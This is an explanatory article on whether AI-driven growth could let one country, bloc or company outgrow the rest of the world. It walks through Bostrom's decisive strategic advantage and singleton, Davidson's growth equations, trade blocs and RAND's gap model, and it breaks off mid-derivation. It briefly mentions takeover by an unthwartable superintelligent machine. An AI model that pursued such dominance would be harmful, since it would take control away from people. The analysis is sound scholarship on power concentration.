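# Decisive advantage through economic dominance: whether AI-driven growth could let one country or company control the world without winning by arms or superintelligence

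## What it would mean to win by economic growth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Writers on the subject have mostly had in mind weapons, or artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people. More recently, a few researchers have considered whether a country, an alliance or perhaps a single company could reach the same position by producing most of the world's output.

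The argument depends on AI because AI that could do nearly all human work might make economies grow much faster than they ever have, and might let whoever was ahead grow fastest. Nobody has seen this happen, so the case for it rests on economic models and analogies with the industrial past. Most economists doubt its starting assumption.

### What Bostrom meant by dominance

"Complete world domination" is a high bar, and what it takes to reach it changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a glossary entry on the discussion site EA Forum, notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Being much stronger than an opponent can also fall well short of domination. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, counts the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as failures against opponents weaker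 by every measure.

An actor may hold a decisive strategic advantage without using it. If it does use it, the result could be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), that agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. People living under one might still pursue quite different aims, much as citizens of a liberal state do. Bostrom thought a singleton was a plausible outcome if one agency gained a decisive technological lead, because it could use that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies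 its security depended on. He added that with good enough surveillance and other security technology, a singleton might last forever.

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not try to rule the world with them. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* gives part of Bostrom's explanation for this kind of restraint, which is that people hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. He doubts that an artificial system would share this hesitation. A country or company building an economic lead would not have to take such a gamble, at least at first, because the lead would grow while ordinary business went on.

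### Three routes

A country or company would win by economic growth if it came to account for so much of the world's output, industry and research that nobody else could match it in anything that costs money. Arms are the oldest route to dominance. A state that could disarm every rival while suffering only harm it could bear could dictate terms to all of them. Another route is exclusive possession of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Its owner could out-plan and out-invent everyone else and, if it wished, use that ability for weapons or sabotage.

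People who urge the United States to race for advanced AI tend to treat economic and military advantage as one goal. Mateusz quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, on a "decisive economic and military advantage". He also quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who pairs "robust military superiority" with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support a coalition of democracies.

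Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) separates the economic route from the others. He considers it distinct because a country could follow it "without acting aggressively towards other countries and without breaking any international norms". The country would trade, invest the proceeds in machines, research and more AI, and keep doing so faster than any other. Its rivals might grow richer in absolute terms while their share of the world total shrank. Unlike an invasion, a widening gap in growth rates would give them no specific date or grievance to point to, so they would presumably find it hard to agree on when to object, let alone how.

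Davidson's detailed argument makes this route look less peaceful than his summary does. He concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. That would mean forbidding its own companies to make profitable sales abroad. States already restrict exports of sensitive technology, as the United States does with AI chips, so the leader could claim to be acting within the rules. The countries denied the technology would probably call the policy hostile, and Davidson explicitly sets aside whether they would use force to stop it. A country with most of the world's factories could also use them to make weapons, so the economic route may turn into a military one.

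### From Bostrom to RAND

In Bostrom's early account, the decisive lead came from a technological breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology. Later writers asked whether the breakthrough had to be sudden. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, argued in a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that a gradual rise in AI capability could also give one actor such a lead. Davidson's August 2025 piece shifted attention from the technology to its effect on the economy.

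Forethought labels the piece speculative, and Davidson says he holds its conclusions lightly. He uses "outgrow the world" to mean producing more than everyone else combined, and eventually over 99 per cent of output. He argues that growth would speed up after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include the automation of both cognitive and physical work, and that larger economies would then widen their lead over smaller ones. He also argues that a leader could seize unowned resources, chiefly solar energy in space.

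*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a February 2026 report by Tobias Sytsma for the policy research organisation RAND, defines its title term as a competitive regime in which economic feedback makes an initial lead in AI capability or deployment reinforce itself. Gaps in productivity and income widen, and the leader's constraints loosen while the follower's tighten. Eventually, barring a large outside shock, no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter strategically.

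The word "regime" matters there because a country that is only slightly ahead may have a decisive economic advantage if its lead has begun to reinforce itself, while one that is far ahead may have none because the gap is closing. Sytsma's shorter essay on the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, distinguishes being ahead from being in a competition that has started to diverge.

Sytsma calls the advantage "a structural capacity for dominance rooted in resource asymmetry" and distinguishes it from the political intent to use it. He does not claim that the leader could compel anyone by force, or that its position would be permanent. He leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance, since that depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice. On his account, a decisive strategic advantage can produce a decisive economic advantage, but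 the economic advantage can also arise on its own. Inferring Bostrom's kind of advantage from Sytsma's therefore requires a further argument that a leader who out-produces the world could control it.

Davidson and Sytsma also measure different things. Davidson measures shares of world output, whereas Sytsma's model tracks the gap in income per head between two blocs. A bloc can be far ahead in income per head without producing more in total. If it had a tenth of its rival's population and ten times its income per head, the two would produce the same amount.

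### Output, doubling times and labour

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. World output is the sum of every country's GDP, and a country's share is its GDP divided by that sum. Forethought puts the American share at about 25 per cent.

In recent history output has grown roughly exponentially, by about the same percentage each year, so it has doubled at fairly regular intervals. The doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the annual growth rate in per cent, so Davidson's figure of a doubling every 30 years or so corresponds to growth of about 2.3 per cent a year. Countries' shares of world output change only when their growth rates differ. In Davidson's example, the American economy is eight times the size of the British one, and it would remain so however long both grew at the same rate.

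Economists usually explain output by two inputs, labour and capital, and the technology that combines them. Labour is human work. Capital is the things people have made to produce other things, such as machines, buildings and computers. A country can add to its capital by investing part of its output, but it cannot add to its labour in the same way, because the workforce grows only as the population does. This limits how much growth extra capital can produce. If capital earns a third of national income, a common textbook assumption, then doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26 per cent. Raising output by another 26 per cent takes twice as much new capital as the first increase did.

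If AI could stand in for workers, labour would no longer limit growth. A country could use its output to add labour as well as capital, by building more computers and robots. Doubling both inputs would double output, which could then be used to double the inputs again. That alone gives fast growth at a steady rate. For the rate to rise, something else has to improve, and the usual candidate is research. If AI does the inventing too, growth adds more researchers, whose discoveries raise the output from the same inputs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, review models in which automating both production and research makes growth double-exponential or hyperbolic. Both are forms of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and Davidson's first argument depends on growth of this kind.

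It also depends on AI replacing labour more or less completely. Sytsma's main model assumes that AGI is a perfect substitute for human workers, though he acknowledges that economists more often treat technology as a complement to them. He also models imperfect substitution and finds that it does not necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage.

### Why most economists doubt the premise

Davidson himself notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. The survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, supports this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that it surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected American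 GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with typical projections by government agencies and private forecasters of 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run.

On average, these economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all household and industrial work faster than humans. If this scenario came true, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050. The American economy would then reach $54.7 trillion in that year instead of $43.7 trillion, an increase of a quarter, which is far too small to outgrow the world. But the economists were far from sure, and their 80 per cent interval for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 per cent.

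The experts' written reasons vary in strength. Several experts pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, but this is weak evidence against the argument that AI would remove the constraint that held those economies back. Others expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in some sectors, or noted that power plants, data centres and chip supply take years to expand. These objections are stronger, because if some necessary work still needs people, a country cannot freely turn its output into labour. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they held different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect an economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI improves, so more impressive AI models would not by themselves settle the dispute.

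In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and say that the explosion in capabilities is already happening. They still judge growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and propose 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They contrast this with predictions from the AI industry: Amodei's 10 to 15 per cent, Aschenbrenner's 30 per cent and beyond, and the advice of the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they read as 100 per cent a year. They limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

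Simple arithmetic shows how much these numbers matter for a country that starts with a quarter of world output and grows at a constant rate indefinitely, while everyone else grows at 2.5 per cent a year.

| Leader's annual growth | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time | Time to reach half of world output | Time to reach 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Median economist under rapid AI progress, in the survey by Karger and colleagues | 20 years | 113 years | 586 years |
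| 7% | Top of the economists' interval, as given by the Forecasting Research Institute | 10 years | 26 years | 133 years |
| 10% | Low end of Amodei's range, as quoted by Moll and Imas | 7 years | 16 years | 81 years |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner, as quoted by Moll and Imas | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 24 years |
| 100% | Douglas, as read by Moll and Imas | 1 year | 1.6 years | 8.5 years |

The set-up favours the leader, since a technology that raised one economy's growth to 10 per cent would presumably raise growth elsewhere too. Even so, at the median economist's growth rate, the leader would take a century to reach half of world output, and others could imitate it throughout that time. Davidson thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to become the vast majority of the world economy, and no growth rate in the economists' interval is close to that. The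 7 per cent row is the hardest for sceptics to answer, because at that rate the leader would reach half of world output within a generation.

Growth forecasts for the United States don't show how the gains would be distributed across countries. In October 2026 the Financial Times published a poll of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, Búsqueda's Spanish-language version of the story, reports that 54 per cent expected many or nearly all G20 countries to see significant economic gains from AI over the coming decade. They expected the gains to come from firms everywhere adopting AI that others had built. Jumana Saleheen, an economist at the asset manager Vanguard, described the adopters as second winners, who gain after a delay. If she is right, output would rise almost everywhere, while countries' shares of world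 output would change much less.

AI's measured economic effects are still small. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three. At an Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2026) event in August, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said that GDP, productivity and employment had not yet changed much, and attributed this to the time transformative technologies take to show up in national statistics. If he is right, the present figures are poor evidence for either camp.

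A minority of economists take explosive growth seriously. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues summarise, put the chance of it by 2100 at roughly even if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Acemoglu considers the near-term adoption of AI that can profitably do only a limited set of tasks, while Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can do almost any task.

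## How accelerating growth could turn a lead into dominance

Fast growth does not increase a leader's relative lead if everyone else grows just as fast. If two economies start at 60 and 40 and both grow at rate g for t years, they reach 60e^(gt) and 40e^(gt). The ratio between them is still 1.5, whether g is 2 per cent a year or 200 per cent. For a modest lead to become dominance, either the larger economy has to grow faster because it is larger, or one economy has to start its boom before the others.

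### When size sets the pace

To illustrate growth that depends on size, Davidson, in his Forethought piece, gives every country the same equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that all countries share. Differentiating gives dY/dt = kY². Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The denominator falls to zero at t = 1/(kY₀), when output would be infinite. Something must stop the process before then, and how far the leader pulls ahead depends largely on when that happens.

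Since 1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt, the reciprocal of output falls by the same amount each year in every country, large or small. The difference between the follower's reciprocal and the leader's, 1/Y(follower) − 1/Y(leader), therefore stays constant.

Suppose world output starts at 100, with the leading bloc producing 60 and the follower 40. The constant is then 1/40 − 1/60, or 1/120. As the leader's output grows without limit, its reciprocal approaches zero and the follower's output approaches 120, so the follower can never exceed three times its starting size. The leader reaches 99 per cent of the total when its output is 11,760, or 196 times its starting size, and the follower's is 119. In the table, the leader starts out growing at 3 per cent a year, so by the equation the follower starts at 2 per cent.

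| Doublings of the leader's output | Years elapsed | Leader's growth rate at that moment | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 16.7 | 6% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 2 | 25.0 | 12% | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 3 | 29.2 | 24% | 480 | 96 | 83% |
| 4 | 31.3 | 48% | 960 | 107 | 90% |
| 7.6 | 33.2 | 588% | 11,760 | 119 | 99% |

The leader's share rises by 7 percentage points in the first 17 years and by 32 in the next 16 and a half. If acceleration stops after two or three doublings, the outcome depends on how it stops. If both blocs return to the same growth rate, their shares stay fixed, with the leader holding 75 per cent after two doublings or 83 per cent after three. That is a commanding position, but the follower's economy is still at least twice its original size.

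It might instead stop because economies have a maximum growth rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a similar pattern for AI capability, in which growth speeds up until the rounds of improvement can get no shorter, then continues at a constant rate, and finally meets a ceiling. The pattern carries over to national output. Suppose the maximum were 12 per cent a year. The leader would reach it in year 25 and the follower nearly 17 years later, by which time the leader would hold 88 per cent. The shares would then stay fixed. A ceiling on the level of output would be better for the follower, which could catch up once the leader stopped growing.

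Davidson means the equation to describe economies after AGI, and at this stage of the argument he assumes that countries neither trade nor copy from each other. The equation is plainly wrong about the present, since it implies that the American economy, eight times the size of the British one, should be growing eight times as fast.

### A head start in time

We can also read the constant in the 60–40 example as a delay, since the follower always reaches a given level of output 16.7 years after the leader. As growth accelerates, an economy can grow more in those 16.7 years.

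If two economies follow the same path T years apart, and output doubles every D years, the leader is 2^(T/D) times as large as the follower. With a doubling time of 30 years, a two-year head start makes the leader about 5 per cent larger. With annual doubling it makes the leader four times as large, and with doubling every six months, 16 times. Davidson's requirement that output should eventually double every couple of years comes from the same arithmetic. A leader 50 per cent larger than its rival, with both growing at 3 per cent, is about 14 years ahead. If output came to double every two years and the leader was still 14 years ahead, it would be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

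How much a head start on AGI would raise a country's share of world output depends on how large its economy already is. If American firms reached AGI two years before anyone else, and the American economy doubled annually in the meantime while the rest of the world barely grew, the American share would rise from 25 to about 57 per cent. A country with 2 per cent of world output and the same head start and growth rate would end up with about 7.5 per cent. Its economy would have to double about every four months to pass half of world output in those two years.

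However, a head start stops increasing the ratio between two economies once the follower is doubling at the same constant rate as the leader. If the two began as equals and the leader started doubling annually two years before the follower, they would settle at 80 and 20 per cent of their combined output. For the leader to reach 99 per cent with the same head start, the doubling time would have to be about three and a half months. If growth keeps accelerating, a fixed delay produces an ever larger ratio. This assumes that the follower doesn't shorten the delay by copying the leader.

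### Why AI might make growth accelerate

Davidson made the underlying case in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. He argued that growth has accelerated before. Until about 1880, extra output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output. Any number of factories can use the same idea at once, so new ideas add to the output gained from extra workers and factories. In the historical estimates he used, world growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900.

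From about 1880, families in the leading economies had fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output then raised incomes rather than the population, and income per head has since grown at a steady 2 per cent or so a year. A country could use its output to build AI workers, so more output would again lead to more workers, who would in turn produce more output.

The most direct historical evidence that size itself matters is the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 comparison of five regions cut off from one another, which Davidson cites. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But five cases are very few, and Davidson allows that Eurasia may simply have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. The ancient figures are also unreliable, and most papers on very long-run growth describe a jump around the industrial revolution instead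 of a smooth acceleration.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the best-specified version of the argument for the present. They show that if AI can substitute for human labour, growth accelerates when λ/φ + β > 1. Here β measures how output responds to more machines and AI workers, and equals 1 if doubling them doubles output, while λ/φ measures the returns to research after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They use a value of 0.32 for λ/φ, based on American productivity data, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent. Growth would then accelerate for any β above 0.68, even if doubling machines and AI workers fell well short of doubling output.

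Their general equation is dY/dt ∝ Y^c, where c measures returns to scale. Davidson's illustration uses c = 2. With β = 1 and their estimate of 0.32 for research, c is only 1.32, and the leader in the 60–40 race gains share much more slowly. After three doublings it holds 68 per cent instead of 83. It has to grow about 21,000-fold, instead of 196-fold, to reach 99 per cent, and the follower can grow some 700-fold before reaching its limit. The larger economy still wins eventually. But Davidson's equation favours the leader, and weaker acceleration makes it more likely that something else will end the race first.

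Land might be one such limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, without efficiency gains, the energy reaching Earth would allow output to grow roughly a thousandfold, while habitable land would allow about a hundredfold increase. If world output stopped growing at a hundred times its present level, the leader in the 60–40 race would hold almost 99 per cent of it under Davidson's equation and about 83 per cent with c = 1.32.

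Erdil and Besiroglu make another argument that does not depend on increasing returns. If an AI system doing one worker's job cost about $15,000 in computing, and an economy saved a fifth of its output, the workforce could grow fast enough to push output growth above 30 per cent a year. But growth would settle at a steady rate. If every country grew at 30 per cent, the world would become much richer while each country's share of world output stayed the same, apart from any gain the first country made before the others started.

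For this reason, the published odds of "explosive growth" are not the odds that anyone will outgrow the world. They are the odds that world output will grow by around 30 per cent a year or more, which might be brief or prolonged and might not favour the largest economy. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at roughly even. In 2021, Davidson put it at more than 10 per cent this century, multiplying a better than 30 per cent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a better than one in three chance that growth then takes off. He also thought long-run stagnation highly plausible.

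### Tasks that AI can't do

The most serious economic objection is that the work AI doesn't automate would limit growth. In a review of Davidson's 2021 report, Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, called 30 per cent growth very unlikely. Farming illustrates his reasoning. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine, but such progress adds little to GDP because it made corn cheap. Agriculture has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent. As an economy gets better at producing some things, more of its spending shifts to the things it still does badly. More self-driving cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster, because travel speed and traffic are the constraints.

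Economists model this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) show that infinite productivity in a share s of the economy multiplies total output by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) if the output of everything else stays the same. If AI takes over a third of GDP, roughly the share they assume cognitive labour earns, and σ is 0.3, total output rises by less than 20 per cent.

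Much of the disagreement between Davidson and Benjamin Jones comes down to σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones calculated that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by about 50 per cent. Davidson, using a σ of two thirds, got a fourfold increase. The same formula gives Jones's figure when σ is about 0.37. Another disagreement is over what happens to the people and machines that automation frees up. Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves them out. Erdil and Besiroglu move them into the remaining tasks. With a tenth of tasks left and σ at one half, they get a hundredfold rise in output, where Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a tenfold rise. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ, but these measure substitution between capital and labour in general, not between particular tasks.

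These are one-off gains. For growth to keep accelerating, automation has to keep spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American business had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if existing machines had improved at their actual pace. The figure depends on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated and when, a step they call heroic, and their paper is a preliminary draft.

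When Jones and Tonetti run their model forward, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. They present this as surprisingly slow, and it is slow as a forecast of living standards. But it would be quick enough for a contest between countries, since under Davidson's equation almost all of the divergence comes in the last few years before income becomes infinite.

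How far the lead grows depends on whether AI can automate the last tasks. If it never manages 5 per cent of all tasks, output in Jones and Tonetti's model rises about 3.6-fold, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, an estimated 0.5 per cent a year. That rise is just under two doublings, which in the 60–40 race would bring the leader's share to about 74 per cent even under Davidson's generous equation. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) likewise holds that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back total output.

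Other recent models make explosive growth look more likely. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors, and output goes to infinity within six years. Two loops reinforce each other in their model. Discoveries in one field speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't change the result if tasks are automated fast enough, which Jones and Tonetti doubt will happen. By contrast, the economists Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of the literature that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. Nobody can settle this with present data, because no economy has automated nearly everything.

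Benjamin Jones objected mainly to the idea that 30 per cent growth could last, because it would make people about a thousand times richer in some 25 years. He found a spell of perhaps a decade more plausible. If the leader's economy grew that fast for a decade, its output would rise about 14-fold. In the 60–40 race, its share would then reach almost 90 per cent under Davidson's equation, and about 70 per cent with c = 1.32.

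### Harder research and political resistance

Growth could also slow because ideas get harder to find. Income per head has grown at only a constant rate for some 80 years, although the number of researchers has grown exponentially. Davidson and Erdil and Besiroglu reply that their models already include this effect, and that a workforce of AI researchers could grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets out a similar condition for AI research itself: each time cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of automated researchers has to at least double too, or each round of progress yields less research effort than the next one needs. Smarter models don't satisfy that condition if their number stays fixed.

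Benjamin Jones adds that science needs experiments as well as theories. An AI system that needed a bigger particle collider to choose between its theories would have to wait for someone to build it. This is a good reason to expect delays, but it does not set a limit on growth.

He also expects the losers to resist. Doctors and lawyers would fight their own replacement, public unions would protect government jobs, and airline owners would oppose whatever made airliners worthless. Governments struggle with such conflicts even at ordinary growth rates. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it unlikely that regulation would block explosive growth, because it would have to hold across most of the world for decades while the price of training AI fell and the rewards for ignoring it were huge. They expect regulation to work something like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping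 it.

Davidson replied to Benjamin Jones that one permissive region would be enough for explosive growth. If one region let AI and robots automate its economy, either the others would copy it or its output would come to dominate the world's. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that growth could be explosive. It also means that uneven regulation could produce the kind of lead in time described above, leaving cautious countries behind.

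### Trade and the 50 per cent condition

In the calculations so far, each economy has grown by itself. But countries that trade extensively pool their markets and inputs, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. Suppose the leading country has 25 per cent of world output, roughly the American share, and the countries producing the other 75 per cent trade with one another but shut it out. The leading country is now the follower, and the constant is 1/25 − 1/75, or 2/75. Its output can never exceed 37.5, one and a half times where it started, while the bloc's output grows without limit.

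Under Forethought's 50 per cent condition, a country with more than half of the world economy can stop trading and still outgrow everyone else, because it is larger than all the others combined. A country with less than half would be outgrown if the rest of the world united. The condition assumes that every country gets the growth-accelerating technology at the same time.

The condition is stricter than necessary if the others are divided. A country with 40 per cent would win against separate blocs of 35 and 25 per cent, because it is larger than either. The leader only has to exceed the largest bloc that can form against it and stay together. If the United States led, that bloc would have to include China, India, the European Union and Japan, with open trade among them. They would have a strong incentive to stay together, but the United States could offer any of them a better deal to leave.

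Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output by leading on AI, and points to Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He calculates that if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 70 per cent of the total. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Britain started from about 1 per cent of the world economy and took four centuries, and a country that starts at a quarter has much less room to increase its share.

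He adds that the United States and its allies together already exceed half, though only just, since the shares he uses add up to about 50.5 per cent. Under his equation, a bloc of that size would have to grow nearly 5,000-fold to reach 99 per cent, and the countries outside it could grow 50-fold in the meantime.

### The price of going it alone

A leader that stops trading gives up the advantages of a larger market. If the 60 and 40 blocs traded freely as one economy, and each kept a constant share, that economy would start at 5 per cent growth by the same equation. After 19 years the leader's part would be worth 1,200, compared with 140 if it had stopped trading. Separation secures the leader's eventual dominance but leaves it much poorer for years.

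The leader would lose less time by separating later. If the two blocs separated only after their joint output had grown 16-fold, the leader would lose about ten months compared with not separating. Davidson makes the same point loosely, saying that a few weeks of slower growth would seem minor once output doubled every week.

Davidson's simple equation treats all output as interchangeable, but real economies need particular goods that only certain countries make. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print advanced chips, and an American economy cut off from it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could build more of those machines. Davidson replies that a sudden break would hurt every country. If each lost two thirds of its output, a United States that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half, and would still be on course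 to outgrow the rest.

That reply assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If the leader, with 60 per cent, loses two thirds of its output while the others, who have kept ASML and Taiwan's chip factories, lose only one third, the leader is left with 20 against their 27, or 43 per cent of the total. It has then put itself on the losing side of the race. The actual damage to each side would depend on which essential steps each controlled at the time.

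Davidson also describes gentler options. He finds it especially plausible that the leader could decouple gradually, so that its output grew more slowly but never fell. The leader could also use the threat of leaving to bargain for terms that kept trade going but let its share rise. The others might accept, since they would know that a break would cap their output at three times its present level. But firms make most trades, and a firm selling abroad has no reason to care about its country's share of world output. The government would still have to block profitable sales, and any sales it allowed would help buyers learn to make the products themselves.

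### Why a winning bloc might split

If a majority can outgrow a minority, then a majority of the winning bloc can later outgrow the rest of that bloc. Davidson imagines a hundred people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, and so might countries.

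He gives four replies. Some would take the risk anyway, just as plotters stage coups even though one coup makes the next easier. A bloc might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group inside it could use to justify excluding the rest. AI might let members bind themselves never to split. And if the winner were a single country, its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the replies about ideology and government power the most convincing.

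The reply from government power is strong for a country, provided its government keeps control of whoever owns the AI. But it doesn't help an alliance, and only an alliance holds a majority today. Shared ideology would help an alliance somewhat, but one with a narrow majority would need that ideology to last a long time. Under Davidson's equation, an alliance with 51 per cent of output would have to multiply its output about 2,400-fold to reach 99 per cent. That takes more than 11 doublings, and the other 49 per cent could still grow 25-fold in the meantime. If members with two of the alliance's 51 percentage points changed sides early on, the other side would have the majority.

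## RAND's model of when a lead widens or fades

In Davidson's equation, the follower never learns from the leader. Sytsma's model for RAND includes several ways for a follower to catch up and several ways for a leader to pull further ahead, and the outcome depends on which are stronger. Like Davidson's equation, the model is theoretical, and Sytsma had no measurements on which to base many of its numbers.

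### Three gaps and three equations

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single kind of good from capital and labour, and labour includes AI systems that can replace a human worker in any job. The technology gap, Δx, is how much more the leader gets out of each worker, human or AI. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more widely the leader uses AI. The hardware gap, Δh, is its lead in the chips, data centres and power that run AI.

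All three gaps are differences between natural logarithms. A gap of zero means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, 1.6 means five times as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

These determine the gap in income per head, Δy. With what Sytsma calls fast capital, investment responds at once to productivity, so the leader builds up capital in step with its other advantages and Δy = Δx + Δz. With slow capital, only 70 per cent of the lead in technology and deployment shows up in income immediately. The rest follows over the following years, as the leader saves and builds up capital.

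Each gap then changes over time:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Parameter | What it stands for | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's outside advantage in technology, deployment and hardware, which lasts for its head start and then fades | 0 to 1 a year each | None; chosen to be wide |
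| λx | How the technology gap acts on itself: negative if the follower copies and the gap decays, positive if better AI speeds up AI research and the gap grows | −0.30 to 0.50 | Research knowledge losing about 15% of its value a year; for the top, estimates of what automated AI research could do |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap decays as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
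| λh | How fast the hardware gap decays as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
| β | Learning by doing: how much running AI at scale improves it | 0 to 1 | None |
| ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 | None |
| μ | How much extra income goes into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending from 0.3% of GDP, roughly today's level, to a wartime 10% |
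| τ | How hard a hardware shortage holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 | None |

A λ of −0.14 means that a gap halves in about five years if nothing adds to it. Sytsma also varies the productivity of an AI worker from 1 to 16 times that of a human, but this productivity figure appears in none of the three equations, so it doesn't affect whether a lead widens.

In this model, hardware counts as scarce when the leader's lead in deployment is larger than its lead in hardware (Δz > Δh). Two blocs equally short of chips and equally far along in using AI would therefore not count as constrained.

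### When a lead widens without an intelligence explosion

Once the head start has faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero and only the feedback remains. Even if all three λ terms are negative, so that each gap would close on its own, the lead can still widen if the gaps reinforce one another.

When hardware is plentiful, a deployment gap of Δz adds βΔz a year to the technology gap, because the leader learns from the AI it runs. Copying by the follower takes away |λx|Δx a year. The two balance when

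Δx = (β/|λx|)Δz

A technology gap of that size adds ρΔx a year to the deployment gap, which is enough to sustain a deployment gap of (ρ/|λz|)Δx. Substituting the one into the other, a deployment gap of Δz can sustain a deployment gap of

[βρ/(λxλz)]Δz

If the fraction in brackets is greater than 1, each trip round the loop leaves a bigger gap than the last. The lead therefore widens when

βρ > λxλz

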